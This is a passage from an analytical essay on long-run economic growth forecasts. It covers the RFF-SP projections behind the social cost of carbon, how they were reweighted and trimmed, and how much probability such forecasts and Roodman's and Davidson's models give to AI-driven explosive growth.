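To set the targets, the researchers took a weighted average, at each date, of the probabilities that the model and the economists gave to incomes below any given level. The National Academies had advised forecasters to rely more on experts at longer horizons, so the economists' weight rises in a straight line from zero in 2030 to 100 percent in 2200, and stays there. It is 12 percent in 2050 and 41 percent in 2100. If the model gives an 8 percent chance that growth to 2100 will exceed some rate, and the economists give 3 percent,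 the target is about 6 percent.

The forecast for 2100 therefore depends more on the statistical model than on the survey, while the OECD forecast for 2300 uses only the survey. The end points of 2030 and 2200 were a judgment call, and different dates would have given a different distribution for 2100.

Many sets of probabilities could match the targets. Rennert and colleagues used a method called iterative proportional fitting, which finds the set closest to equal weights. If w_k is the probability of path k, it minimises

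penalty = Σ w_k · ln(2000 · w_k)

which is zero when every path has the same probability. The computer scales the weights to match the targets for one date, then for the next. Each adjustment upsets the previous match, so it repeats the cycle until all the dates fit.

As a made-up example, suppose there are six paths and the targets are a 60 percent chance that growth averages less than 2 percent a year to 2100, and a 70 percent chance that it averages less than 2 percent a year to 2300.

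| Path | Growth to 2100 | Growth to 2300 | Starting weight | After matching 2100 | After matching 2300 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | 0.6% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 24.5% |
| B | 1.5% | 1.2% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 24.5% |
| C | 1.7% | 2.3% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 11.0% |
| D | 2.4% | 1.6% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 17.5% | 21.0% |
| E | 2.6% | 2.2% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
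| F | 3.5% | 3.1% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 9.5% |

Growth to 2100 is below 2 percent on paths A, B and C, so the first step raises their combined weight from 50 to 60 percent. The second step does the same for A, B and D, on which growth to 2300 is below 2 percent. But this leaves A, B and C with 65 percent instead of 60, so the two steps are repeated. By the end, mean growth to 2300 has fallen from 1.8 to 1.5 percent, although none of the paths has changed.

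The example also shows that reweighting can't create a future the model never produced. If the experts had put a 5 percent chance on growth above 4 percent, no set of weights could have matched it, because no path grows that fast. Reweighting also always gives paths E and F the same weight, because they are on the same side of both cut-offs. In the real projections, the highest cut-off is the 99th percentile. The targets fix the total probability above it, but the model's paths determine how far above it growth can go.

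The economists' forecasts had a lower median and a narrower range than the model's, so the reweighting took probability away from fast growth and from both extremes. The National Academies had wanted expert judgment to allow for futures unlike the past, but for growth it reduced the uncertainty. The project's panel of nine demographers had the opposite effect on the population projections. They thought the statistical model's range for birth rates in 2300 was too narrow, so the researchers widened it.

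### Trimming the extreme values

Rennert and colleagues also limited how far the model's paths could go. According to the study's appendix, they used the Maddison database, which goes back to 1500 for some countries, to find the fastest and slowest growth that any country had sustained over every horizon from 1 to 150 years. Over 50 years, the fastest was 7.0 percent a year in Equatorial Guinea from 1958 to 2008, and the slowest was −2.4 percent a year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1954 to 2004.

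Few countries have records long enough to set limits for the later part of the forecast, so the researchers added a second pair of bounds from the survey. These are −0.88 and +5.1 percent a year, the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the performance-weighted forecast for average growth to 2300. At each horizon, the looser bound applies.

At 50 years, the upper limit is Equatorial Guinea's growth rate of 7.0 percent a year, which would make a country 29 times as rich. No country in the database has grown by more than 3 percent a year for a century, so at 100 years the survey's 5.1 percent is the looser bound. It allows incomes to rise 145-fold over the century and about 1.1 million-fold by 2300.

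The researchers kept the paths that crossed a bound but replaced every income beyond it with the bound itself. This changed less than 1 percent of the yearly country incomes in each tail.

They trimmed the tails in consultation with James Stock, one of the model's authors, and gave several reasons. No country had ever experienced such extreme growth for so long, and the surveyed economists also considered it very unlikely. The implied incomes seemed implausible as well. Growth of 5 percent a year to 2300 would raise average world income to more than $10 billion per person, and growth of −1 percent would reduce it by more than 90 percent. Finally, they thought these outcomes came from the model's assumptions about the shape of its distributions and not from the historical data.

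### Precedent as a limit

Past growth records are a weak guide to what is possible, because they have been broken before. Before 1800, as far as historians can tell, no country had sustained growth of nearly 2 percent a year for a century. A forecaster in 1800 who treated past growth as the limit would have ruled out the ninefold rise in OECD incomes since 1900. Equatorial Guinea's growth set a new 50-year record, so a limit based on data up to 1958 would have excluded it.

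For rich countries, the limits are generous as long as growth keeps working as it has so far. The fastest growth on record took place in countries that were catching up or had found oil, and countries at the technological frontier have never grown nearly as fast. But if a new technology changed how growth works, the old records would be a poor guide to the new maximum.

The survey's bounds only partly solve this problem, because the economists gave their 1st and 99th percentiles, and the 0.5th and 99.5th depend on the curves that the researchers fitted to those answers.

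Rennert and colleagues are probably right that the model's extreme outcomes come from its assumptions. The model is therefore a poor guide to the probability of extreme growth, but that isn't evidence that the true probability is lower. The researchers kept the values just inside the bounds, even though those values depend on the same assumptions.

The trimming makes little difference to the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. It matters much more for the probability of a one-in-a-thousand outcome, which would partly reflect where the researchers put the limits.

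### The resulting distribution

The researchers next turned the country paths into a world forecast. The model lacked 71 of the 184 countries they needed, and those 71 together produce about 3 percent of world GDP. The researchers gave each missing country the growth path of a country with a similar income, usually on the same continent and at a similar latitude. They then drew 10,000 pairs of growth and population paths, and for each pair they divided total GDP by world population to get world GDP per person. Rennert and colleagues published all 10,000 draws, with the population and GDP of every country in every year.

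*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) gives the distribution of average growth in world GDP per capita from 2020 to 2300. The last column converts that growth into income.

| Percentile | Average growth, 2020 to 2300 | Income per person in 2300, relative to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.17% a year | 1.6 times |
| 50th | 0.88% a year | 12 times |
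| 95th | 2.7% a year | 1,700 times |

The median is less than half of the 2.0 percent a year that Müller and colleagues' model gives for the next century. Part of the gap comes from the economists' pessimism and from the longer horizon, since the median growth rate falls over time. Another part probably comes from population. Müller and colleagues averaged countries' growth rates using their 2017 populations, but the RFF-SPs use each year's total. Africa's share of the world population will probably rise for a long time, which lowers average income even if every country's growth stays the same.

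The merger changed the forecasts for this century less. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), a review that uses the projections, reports that projected mean US growth falls from 1.7 percent in 2021 to about 1.5 percent between 2030 and 2100, and declines further after that. The middle of the original model's range for the United States over a century was about 1.65 percent.

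The RFF-SPs' global median path is slightly above SSP3, the slow-growth scenario among the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The slowest pathway in the version Christensen and colleagues used grew by 1.0 percent a year to 2100, so the RFF-SPs' median growth rate for this century is probably somewhat higher. SSP1, SSP2 and the fast-growing SSP5 are above the median but inside the 90 percent range. The pathways therefore leave out many of the slow-growth futures in the lower half of the distribution.

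No single pathway is close to the median on every measure. The medians for population and carbon dioxide emissions are both closest to SSP2. SSP5's population is below the 5th percentile for almost the whole period, while its emissions are above the 99th percentile until the middle of the next century.

The emissions forecast comes from ten specialists, who took future climate policy into account. Several of them thought fast growth would eventually help countries stop using fossil fuels. Their forecast is far below the high-emissions warning from the 2018 survey, which assumed little climate policy.

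### Why the low tail mattered more to climate economists

When the discount rate rises with growth, very rich futures add little to the social cost of carbon because their losses are heavily discounted. Rennert and colleagues tested how much the extremes matter by dropping the 1 percent of futures with the highest incomes in 2300 and the 1 percent with the lowest. The table gives the mean social cost of carbon in 2020 dollars per tonne, calculated with the DICE model's damage function.

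| Discount rate | All futures | Without the top and bottom 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to growth, starting near 3% | $61.4 | $60.6 |
| Linked to growth, starting near 2% | $168.4 | $167.9 |
| Constant 3% | $194 | $96 |
| Constant 2% | $1,557 | $450 |

With a constant discount rate of 2 percent, the dropped futures account for about 70 percent of the estimate, and nearly all of that comes from the richest ones. With growth-linked discounting they hardly matter, and even dropping the top and bottom 10 percent changes the estimate by less than 1.5 percent. So the researchers could trim the upper tail for this purpose, and they had little reason to find out exactly how likely extreme growth was.

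Slower growth modestly raises the estimate under growth-linked discounting. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) finds a larger difference between whole scenarios, with the world's cost of carbon almost twice as high under SSP3 as under SSP5.

The low tail may matter more than these calculations suggest. Reguant pointed out that they treat growth as unrelated to the climate, although severe warming could slow growth. Poor people and countries have also often failed to adapt to climate change, so warming might destroy a larger share of income in a poor future than in a rich one. The 2022 study allows for this in farming. A tenfold rise in income roughly halves the share of GDP lost to lower harvests for a given amount of warming, because agriculture makes up a smaller part of a richer country's economy.

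### The 2022 estimate

The 2022 study put the social cost of carbon at $185 per tonne, 3.6 times the US government's interim value of $51, with a 90 percent range of $44 to $413. Müller, Stock and Watson, who created the statistical model, co-wrote the study, which used a reweighted version of their model.

Rennert and colleagues broke down the increase by starting from DICE and replacing its parts in steps.

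| Version | Mean social cost of carbon | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | $44 | |
| New growth, population, emissions and climate projections, with growth-linked discounting from about 3% | $59 | 11% |
| New damage estimates | $80 | 15% |
| Discounting from about 2% | $185 | 74% |

The first step added the RFF-SPs along with a new climate model and a new way of discounting, so the table doesn't show the effect of the RFF-SPs alone. Most of the increase came from the lower discount rate. Doubts about the growth forecasts are therefore no particular reason to reject the whole estimate, and its high value isn't evidence that the forecasts are right.

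### Use and withdrawal in the United States

EPA published its own report in November 2023 as part of the analysis for a rule on pollution from oil and gas production. Its central value, $190 per tonne, was close to the 2022 estimate. Cropper, an outside reviewer, called the report a "huge advance" in comments that EPA (2023) released, and praised its use of probability distributions for population, GDP and emissions.

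The projections had an official role only briefly. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the working group on the social cost of carbon and withdrew its guidance. The order also directed EPA to consider removing the calculation from federal decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) notes that federal agencies had used such estimates since 2008.

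Clark (2025) then announced in a White House memo of 5 May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate and that agencies would need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that this ended the use of the $190 figure.

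Clark argued that the uncertainties, including the difficulty of predicting economic growth in every country, were too great for a dollar estimate to be useful. The RFF-SPs support the premise that growth is hard to predict, since their 90 percent range for income in 2300 runs from less than twice today's level to 1,700 times that level. But this uncertainty is a weak reason to leave climate damages out of an analysis, because omitting them effectively counts them as zero, and the growth-linked estimates barely change when the most extreme growth paths are removed.

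In February 2026, EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and the endangerment finding, its formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Its analysis of the repeal left out the cost of the extra emissions. Joshua Linn and Kristen McCormack object in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) that good practice is to include such costs and account for the uncertainty explicitly. Resources for the Future, their employer, created the projections and so has a stake in the debate, but the National Academies recommended the same approach in 2017.

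### Current research

Researchers still use the RFF-SPs, although the government has stopped. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* uses them as its default scenario. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) acknowledges the value of probabilistic projections but uses the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. It tests climate policies by adding them to a scenario with no new climate policies, whereas the RFF-SPs already include the policies that experts expect. This is a reason to avoid the RFF-SPs' emissions paths in such a study, but it is unrelated to the quality of their growth forecasts.

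The age of the growth forecasts is a more general problem. The historical data end in 2017, and the interviews with economists took place in 2019 and 2020, so studies that use the projections in 2026 rely on judgments that predate most of the recent progress in AI.

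## How much probability these distributions give to explosive growth

None of the forecasts gives a probability for explosive growth. They give percentiles for average growth over periods of 75 to 280 years, and only one forecast includes a percentile above the 95th. Growth rates are per person, in percent per year.

| Forecast | Area and period | Middle | Stated range | Highest stated percentile |
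|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies' example | World, 2010–2100 | 2.1 | 0.6 to 3.6 (90%) | 95th: 3.6 |
| Single-series method, data from 1901 | United States, 75 years | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 (90%) | 95th: 3.3 |
| Müller and colleagues' model | World, 100 years | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 (67%) | 84th: 3.0 |
| 2018 survey | World, 2010–2100 | 2.1 | 0.6 to 3.5 (80%) | 90th: 3.5 |
| Resources for the Future survey | OECD, to 2300 | – | −0.6 to 4.4 (98%) | 99th: 4.4 |
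| RFF-SPs | World, 2020–2300 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 2.7 (90%) | 95th: 2.7 |

All of these numbers are far below 30 percent, but they are averages over several generations. To compare them with explosive growth, we need to know how much a short period of it would raise the average.

### What a burst does to the average

Suppose that between 2010 and 2100 income per person grows by 30 percent in some years and by 2 percent in all the others. The last column gives the probability of average growth higher than this scenario produces, using the normal distribution from the 2018 survey (mean 2.06 percent, standard deviation 1.12 percentage points).

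| Years at 30% | Average growth, 2010–2100 | Income in 2100, relative to 2010 | Chance of a higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 5.9 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.6 times | 42% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 20 times | 12% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 67 times | 0.7% |
| 20 | 7.6% | 760 times | 1 in 3 million |

The last column shows how unusual each average would be, not how likely a burst is. The 42 percent is the probability that growth averages more than 2.3 percent, and nearly all of it comes from ordinary growth. One explosive year would hardly be noticeable in the average, five would still leave it inside the economists' 80 percent range, and twenty would produce an average that is almost impossible under the normal curve.

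A burst could also follow a long period of stagnation. Eighty years of no growth followed by ten years at 30 percent would average 3.0 percent a year, which is about the 79th percentile of the survey's curve. A century that most people would consider extraordinary can therefore have an unremarkable average growth rate.

Similarly, a forecast of average growth to 2100 gives almost no information about a burst that starts shortly before then. If explosive growth begins in 2098 and continues for decades, only three years of it count towards the average, which comes to 2.8 percent.

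Forecasts of average growth to 2300 include later bursts but spread each one over more years. The median growth rate in the RFF-SPs is 0.88 percent a year. Adding ten years at 30 percent to a path with that growth rate raises its average to 1.8 percent, well below the 95th percentile of 2.7 percent. Reaching that percentile takes twenty years at 30 percent. If growth in the OECD is otherwise 1 percent a year, reaching the economists' 99th percentile of 4.4 percent takes about 37 such years.

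These distributions give very little probability to explosive growth that starts well before 2100 and lasts for decades. We can infer much less from them about the probability of a burst that is short or starts late in the century.

### How much depends on the shape of the curve

The 0.7 percent and the one in 3 million both come from the far end of a curve that the researchers fitted to percentiles between the 10th and the 90th. Other curves fit those percentiles about as well, including a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails. If it has the same centre and 90th percentile as the normal curve, its 25th and 75th percentiles differ from the normal curve's by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small a difference for economists to notice if they round their answers to the nearest half point.

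The way researchers combine the experts matters too, as the interim curves from the Modeling Uncertainty Project show.

| Curve | Average above 4.8% | Average above 7.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Final survey, normal | 0.7% | 1 in 3 million |
| Final survey, Student t with the same 90th percentile | 2.6% | 1 in 260 |
| First 11 experts, percentiles averaged | 1.5% | 1 in 600,000 |
| First 11 experts, probabilities averaged | 5.9% | 1 in 1,300 |

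Although all four rows use answers from the same survey, the chance of an average above 4.8 percent varies across them by a factor of about eight, and the chance of one above 7.6 percent by a factor of more than ten thousand. Most of the tail comes from only a few experts. Expert 9, who had the highest mean, accounts for about half of the 5.9 percent. Expert 6, who had an ordinary mean of 2.2 percent but was very uncertain, accounts for about half of the 1 in 1,300.

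We can't tell from past forecasts which shape is right. The 2021 version of *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tests 68 percent intervals for growth in GDP per capita at horizons of up to 50 years. For several models, the intervals contained the outcome about 68 percent of the time in the median country. That is a good result for the middle of the distribution, but the test counts only how many outcomes fall outside the interval, so a distribution with very thin tails can pass it as easily as one with fat tails.

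### An explosive decade in the 113-country model

The statistical model describes growth year by year, so we can use it to examine explosive growth more directly. Müller and colleagues work in logarithms, in which growth of 30 percent is 26.2 points a year. Their central estimate of the long-run mean is about 1.9 points, so underlying growth would have to be more than 24 points above its mean to reach 30 percent.

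The typical size of such deviations, σ_m, cannot exceed 2.0 points under their prior. At that limit, an explosive decade is about twelve standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability of less than one in 10³² under a normal distribution. At the central estimate of 1.13 points, it is more than twenty-one standard deviations away. Yearly noise typically amounts to about one point when averaged over ten years, and including it still leaves the decade more than ten standard deviations from the mean.

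Müller and colleagues built the model to project the growth process of the past century, in which underlying growth moves by a percentage point or two over generations. The probability of one in 10³² is so small because the model leaves no room for a different process, so the figure isn't an estimate of the actual chance of explosive growth.

The century average overstates the chance that the same model gives to explosive growth. A century with ten years of 30 percent growth and ninety years of 2 percent growth averages 4.5 percent a year. If the model's distribution for the world is roughly normal, it gives about a 0.6 percent chance to a higher average. But in almost all of those futures, growth is around 4 or 5 percent for most of the century, and no decade is explosive.

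The 0.6 percent chance of a 4.5 percent average depends on the prior for σ_m. Halving the prior lowers the chance to about 0.07 percent, and raising the prior by half increases it to about 2 percent. The chance is therefore uncertain by a factor of about thirty, even without considering AI.

### Would an explosive decade break the limits in the RFF-SPs?

Rennert and colleagues cap each country's total income growth since the start of the forecast, so whether an explosive decade fits under the caps depends on when it happens.

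Ten years of 30 percent growth make a country 13.8 times as rich. If that decade falls within the first fifty years and growth is otherwise 2 percent, the country is about 30 times as rich after fifty years, just above the cap of 29 times. From about 81 years after the start, around 2100, the cap of 5.1 percent a year is high enough to allow one explosive decade. It does not allow two until about 162 years after the start.

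The researchers hold income at the cap instead of dropping paths that exceed it, so their procedure would turn an early explosion lasting several decades into growth of 5 to 7 percent a year. In practice the caps have almost no effect, because the statistical model that supplies the paths does not produce explosive decades. A set of 10,000 draws will not contain an event with a probability of one in 10³².

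### Which causes matter most

Six features of these forecasts keep their upper tails thin. We can judge how much some of them matter by changing them one at a time.

The assumption of a normal distribution matters most in the statistical model. If the deviations in underlying growth instead had a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 2.0 points, the probability of an explosive decade would be about 1 in 1,600 rather than less than 1 in 10³². No data support or rule out that particular distribution.

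The data start in 1900. Extending them further back would make little difference by itself, but it would matter a great deal in combination with a different kind of model. According to the figures that Davidson uses, growth in gross world product first exceeded 0.3 percent a year around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. In a model that measures changes in percentage points, this is a rise of 2.7 points, and another rise of the same size would bring growth to 5.7 percent. Growth of 30 percent would repeat the earlier change only in a model that treats that change as a tenfold increase.

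The assumption that growth returns to its mean has a smaller effect. With σ_m at 1.13 points and a half-life of 100 years, the underlying growth rate a century from now has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. If deviations never faded but the yearly steps stayed the same size, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points, and growth of 30 percent would still be more than eighteen standard deviations away.

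Trimming matters least, for the reason already given. It would become important only if someone replaced the model with one that could produce explosive growth and kept the caps.

The main problem with the surveys is the limited range of percentiles they asked for. But Resources for the Future asked for the 99th percentile, and its results suggest that asking about more extreme percentiles is not enough to make forecasters include explosive growth. If Müller and colleagues' distribution for the OECD is roughly normal, its 99th percentile for average growth over a century is about 3.9 percent a year. The economists' 99th percentile was probably lower, since their forecasts had lower medians and narrower ranges. Eight years of explosive growth before 2100, with growth of 1.5 percent in the other years, would raise the average above 3.9 percent.

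The effect of not prompting the economists about AI is harder to judge. Like the 2018 survey, the survey by Rennert and colleagues showed them only recent growth, in a spreadsheet of OECD income from 1915 to 2014. Many of them evidently thought about technology in general, but nobody asked them what would happen if machines could do most human work.

### Davidson's reading of the 2018 survey

Davidson considered whether the 2018 survey was a good reason to dismiss explosive growth. According to Davidson, all the experts were at least 90 percent sure that growth would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. Each could still have believed in a 9 percent chance of explosive growth, but Davidson thought this unlikely because the answers fitted normal curves that give such growth a probability far below 1 percent.

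The first of these claims does not quite match the interim results, in which the curve fitted to Expert 9's answers has a 90th percentile of 5.8 percent. The expert may have revised the answers before the final study, or the curve's 90th percentile may be higher than the one the expert gave.

The 9 percent is not a strict maximum either. It holds only if explosive growth would push the average above an expert's 90th percentile, which a short or late burst might not do. But the answers give some evidence against a 9 percent chance of a long burst. If an economist saw a 9 percent chance of decades of explosive growth and otherwise expected growth to follow a normal distribution, their 90th percentile would be about 60 percent further from the median than their 10th percentile, because nearly all the ordinary outcomes would have to fit below the 90th. The pooled answers are nearly symmetric,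 with the 90th percentile 1.41 points above the mean and the 10th 1.46 points below it.

Davidson was therefore probably right that the typical respondent did not have a probability near 9 percent in mind. But the same check cannot detect a small probability. With a 2 percent chance of explosive growth, the 90th percentile would be only about 6 percent further from the median than the 10th percentile is, and rounding would hide the difference. So the good fit of the normal curves is not evidence that the probability is far below 1 percent.

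Davidson cautions that the experts surveyed did not specialise in forecasts of this kind, that the survey did not prompt them to consider AI or the acceleration of growth before 1900, and that they had no chance to comment on outcomes they considered less than 10 percent likely.

The experts' lack of specialisation is a reason to trust the survey less, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts were too high or too low. Davidson thinks they might have given explosive growth a higher probability with suitable prompts, which is plausible, but the survey can't show how much higher. The lack of questions about unlikely outcomes is the most serious problem, because it matters whatever the experts believed.

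Even so, the survey is evidence against a high probability of explosive growth. If most respondents had thought there was a 20 percent chance that decades of explosive growth would begin by mid-century, their 90th percentiles would have been far above 3.5 percent.

### Allowing for a new growth regime

All of the calculations so far extend a single distribution into its tail. A different approach is to suppose that growth may switch to a new regime, meaning a period in which the process behind growth is different and the old averages no longer apply. If the switch has probability p, the overall forecast is a mixture of two distributions:

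P(average above x) = (1 − p) · P_old(average above x) + p · P_new(average above x)

With twenty explosive years, growth would average 7.6 percent to 2100. Under the survey's normal curve, the old regime has a 1 in 3 million chance of exceeding that average. If p is 1 percent and the new regime, if it comes, always brings at least twenty explosive years, the overall probability is 1 percent, almost all of it from the new regime.

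The true tail is therefore at least about p, if a switch would come early enough and last long enough to push the average past the threshold. If only half of the possible switches would do so, it is at least about half of p. Either way, a better estimate of the old regime's tail would barely change the answer. Even if the 1 in 3 million were too low by a factor of a thousand, the total would rise only from 1 percent to about 1.03 percent.

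Data from the old regime are good evidence about P_old but provide little evidence about p. If one forecaster thinks growth will stay in its present regime until 2100 and another thinks it will switch in 2050, both expect the same growth up to now, so no growth figure published so far can favour one over the other. This is why Davidson considers the standard models suitable for projecting growth if this century resembles the last one, but poorly equipped to judge whether it will.

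Direct estimates of p are much higher than the probabilities in these tails. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 percent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu weighed twelve arguments in 2023 and gave even odds of such growth by the end of the century, while stressing how uncertain this was.

The mixture argument cannot reconcile these estimates with the 2018 survey. If p is 30 percent and most of the possible switches lead to long bursts before 2100, the 90th percentile of average growth must be an explosive outcome, but the economists put it at 3.5 percent. A forecaster can accept their percentiles and add a p of a few percent, because the survey does not cover that part of the distribution. To accept 30 percent, a forecaster has to conclude that the economists' 90th percentile was wrong, or that most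 of the explosive growth would come too late in the century to raise the average much.

### The evidence from a steady century

The obvious reply is that the past century does provide some evidence about p. Electricity, the car and the computer all spread through the rich economies after 1900 and changed how people worked, but growth stayed within a narrow range. In Müller and colleagues' data, US growth was slower from 1991 to 2017, as computers and the internet spread, than in the two generations before. If new technologies could easily start a new growth regime, one of these should have done so.

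We can test this reply by assuming that a switch has the same chance every year. The table shows, for different yearly chances, the probability of going 120 years without a switch and the probability of a switch between 2027 and 2100.

| Yearly chance of a switch | Chance of 120 years without one | Chance of a switch by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 55% | 31% |
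| 1% | 30% | 52% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 84% |

A century of steady growth is strong evidence against the last row and moderate evidence against the one above it, but it barely distinguishes between the first three. 120 years of steady growth are only 1.8 times as likely with a yearly chance of 0.01 percent as with 0.5 percent, even though the first chance implies a p of less than 1 percent and the second implies a p of 31 percent. Someone who started with a very low p therefore has good reason to keep it, while someone who started at 31 percent has to lower it only modestly.

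Counting technologies instead of years is closer to the reply's argument. Suppose that each major technology has the same unknown chance of starting a new regime, and that every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely at the outset. After k technologies have failed to start one, the chance for the next is 1/(k + 2). With electricity and computing as the only two cases, that is 25 percent. With ten cases it is 8 percent, and it takes about a hundred to reach 1 percent. The starting assumption favours explosive growth, since it gives the first technology a 50 percent chance. A more sceptical assumption would give lower numbers, but they would then depend mostly on that assumption and very little on the record.

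Both tests treat AI as a draw from the same distribution as earlier technologies. That is reasonable for someone who expects AI to be about as important as electricity, and for that person the century of steady growth is direct evidence that p is low. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could replace workers across the whole economy, since no technology of the past century did that.

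Steady growth is also compatible with a process that is already accelerating. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a feedback loop in which research speeds up further research. Growth eventually explodes if the returns to research are above a critical level, and without random variation the waiting time is

T* = 1/(ε · g)

where g is the current growth rate and ε is the margin above the critical level. The paper is about AI development, but the formula also works as an illustration for a whole economy. If g is 2 percent and ε is 0.1, the explosion is 500 years away, and growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent in the first hundred years. Nobody could reliably detect such a small rise in data as noisy as those since 1900.

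The paper also proves that if ε could be arbitrarily close to zero, the chance of waiting longer than t years, given that an explosion eventually happens, falls only in proportion to 1/t. Long quiet periods are therefore quite likely even if growth eventually explodes. This weakens the reply but does little to raise p, because the values of ε that best explain a quiet century also imply that the explosion is centuries away.

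A simpler version of the reply is that growth of 30 percent is too far outside anything ever observed. Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have failed before, since growth of 0.3 percent in 1400 and of 3 percent around 1900 were both beyond the earlier range. That is correct, but a rule that fails occasionally can still be right most of the time. In the data Davidson uses, growth first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, so it rose tenfold twice in 69 centuries, which implies a chance of about 3 percent per century. Counting only from 1400 gives one tenfold rise in five centuries, or 20 percent per century. These are rough starting points for p, because the ancient figures are very uncertain and two events are a tiny sample. An estimate far from them, such as one in a thousand or 50 percent, needs an argument about AI itself.

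## Forecasts from growth theory and ten thousand years of data

Researchers have used output records covering much more than a century, along with theories of economic growth, to estimate the chance of a new growth regime.

### One equation for 12,000 years

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving that funds work on risks from AI. The equation is

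dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) · dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) · dW

Y is gross world product, and dY is its change over a very short time, dt. The last term adds random shocks, dW, whose size depends on σ. Without that term, the growth rate is s · Y^B + δ, where s · Y^B is growth from reinvesting output in people, machines and ideas, and δ is a constant rate of decay or growth.

The most important number is B. If B is zero, the economy's size has no effect on its growth rate. If B is above zero, a bigger economy tends to grow faster, and if it kept accelerating this way along a smooth path, it would reach infinite output in a finite time.

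The record has 36 estimates, starting with $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each). For any choice of s, B, δ and σ, a formula gives the probability of each estimate given the one before it. Roodman chose the values that make the whole record most probable, and gave the oldest estimates about a third of the weight of modern ones. This gave a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

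Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model makes an eventual explosion almost certain, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. Growth passes 30 percent before then. Davidson reports that the model's median forecast for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, treats the prediction of it as a sign that the equation must stop applying at some point. New ideas take time to spread, and the supply of energy is limited. Explosive growth could also end badly, as in a related simulation where production uses up natural resources and output shoots up, then collapses.

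### The miss since 1960

Roodman tested the model by refitting it to the data that preceded each output estimate and checking where that estimate fell in the forecast distribution. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two estimates, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th, so the model badly underpredicted the Industrial Revolution. Since 1960 it has overpredicted, and growth has been steadier than the model implies.

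Recent growth has fallen well short of the smooth curve behind the model. With B at 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, that curve implies growth of 6 to 7 percent a year in 2019 and about 9 percent in 2026. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 percent a year, and growth has not come close to 9 percent since.

The forecast of 2043 therefore depends on growth jumping back up to the curve. If growth instead starts from 3 percent today and accelerates at the historical pace (B = 0.55), it takes about 55 years to reach 30 percent, so explosive growth arrives around 2080. Even this date assumes that the acceleration resumes immediately, and sixty years of data show no sign of acceleration.

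### Doubts about the ancient data

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so figures for early dates rely on historians' population estimates. Those estimates are based on scattered censuses and on how many people a given kind of farming could feed, and later authors often copied earlier ones. For dates before 1500 that lack an income estimate, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption fails for the Black Death, because average income in Europe probably rose after the plague, but the series shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400.

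Roodman tested how much such errors matter by changing the data and refitting the model.

| Data | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Ancient output much lower (by 63 percent in 10,000 BCE) | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Ancient output much higher (2.7 times in 10,000 BCE) | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Record extended back to 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Record extended back, and yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

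The forecast date barely moves, so errors in the level of ancient output are not a serious problem. But the first two tests shift all the old estimates in the same direction, and they can't show whether growth rose gradually or in one or two jumps. Most papers on very long-run growth favour a single change around the Industrial Revolution. If growth jumped once for reasons specific to that period, the record gives much less reason to expect continued acceleration.

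In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones accepts that growth sped up enormously, because if income per person had always grown as fast as it has since 1870, people in earlier centuries would have been too poor to survive. But he objects to calling the change a tenfold rise that could happen again. That ratio depends on the least reliable numbers in the record, and if early growth was 0.03 percent instead of 0.3 percent, the rise was a hundredfold. The increase of about 3 percentage points is much more certain, and nobody has ever seen an increase of 30 percentage points.

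Davidson again replies that such reasoning would once have ruled out growth of 3 percent. But this gives no reason to think another tenfold rise is likely. To judge that, we need to know what caused the earlier rise.

### Why growth slows when the population stops growing

The leading explanation starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A country that doubles its workers and machines can duplicate every factory and produce twice as much without reinventing anything. If it also has better ideas, its output more than doubles.

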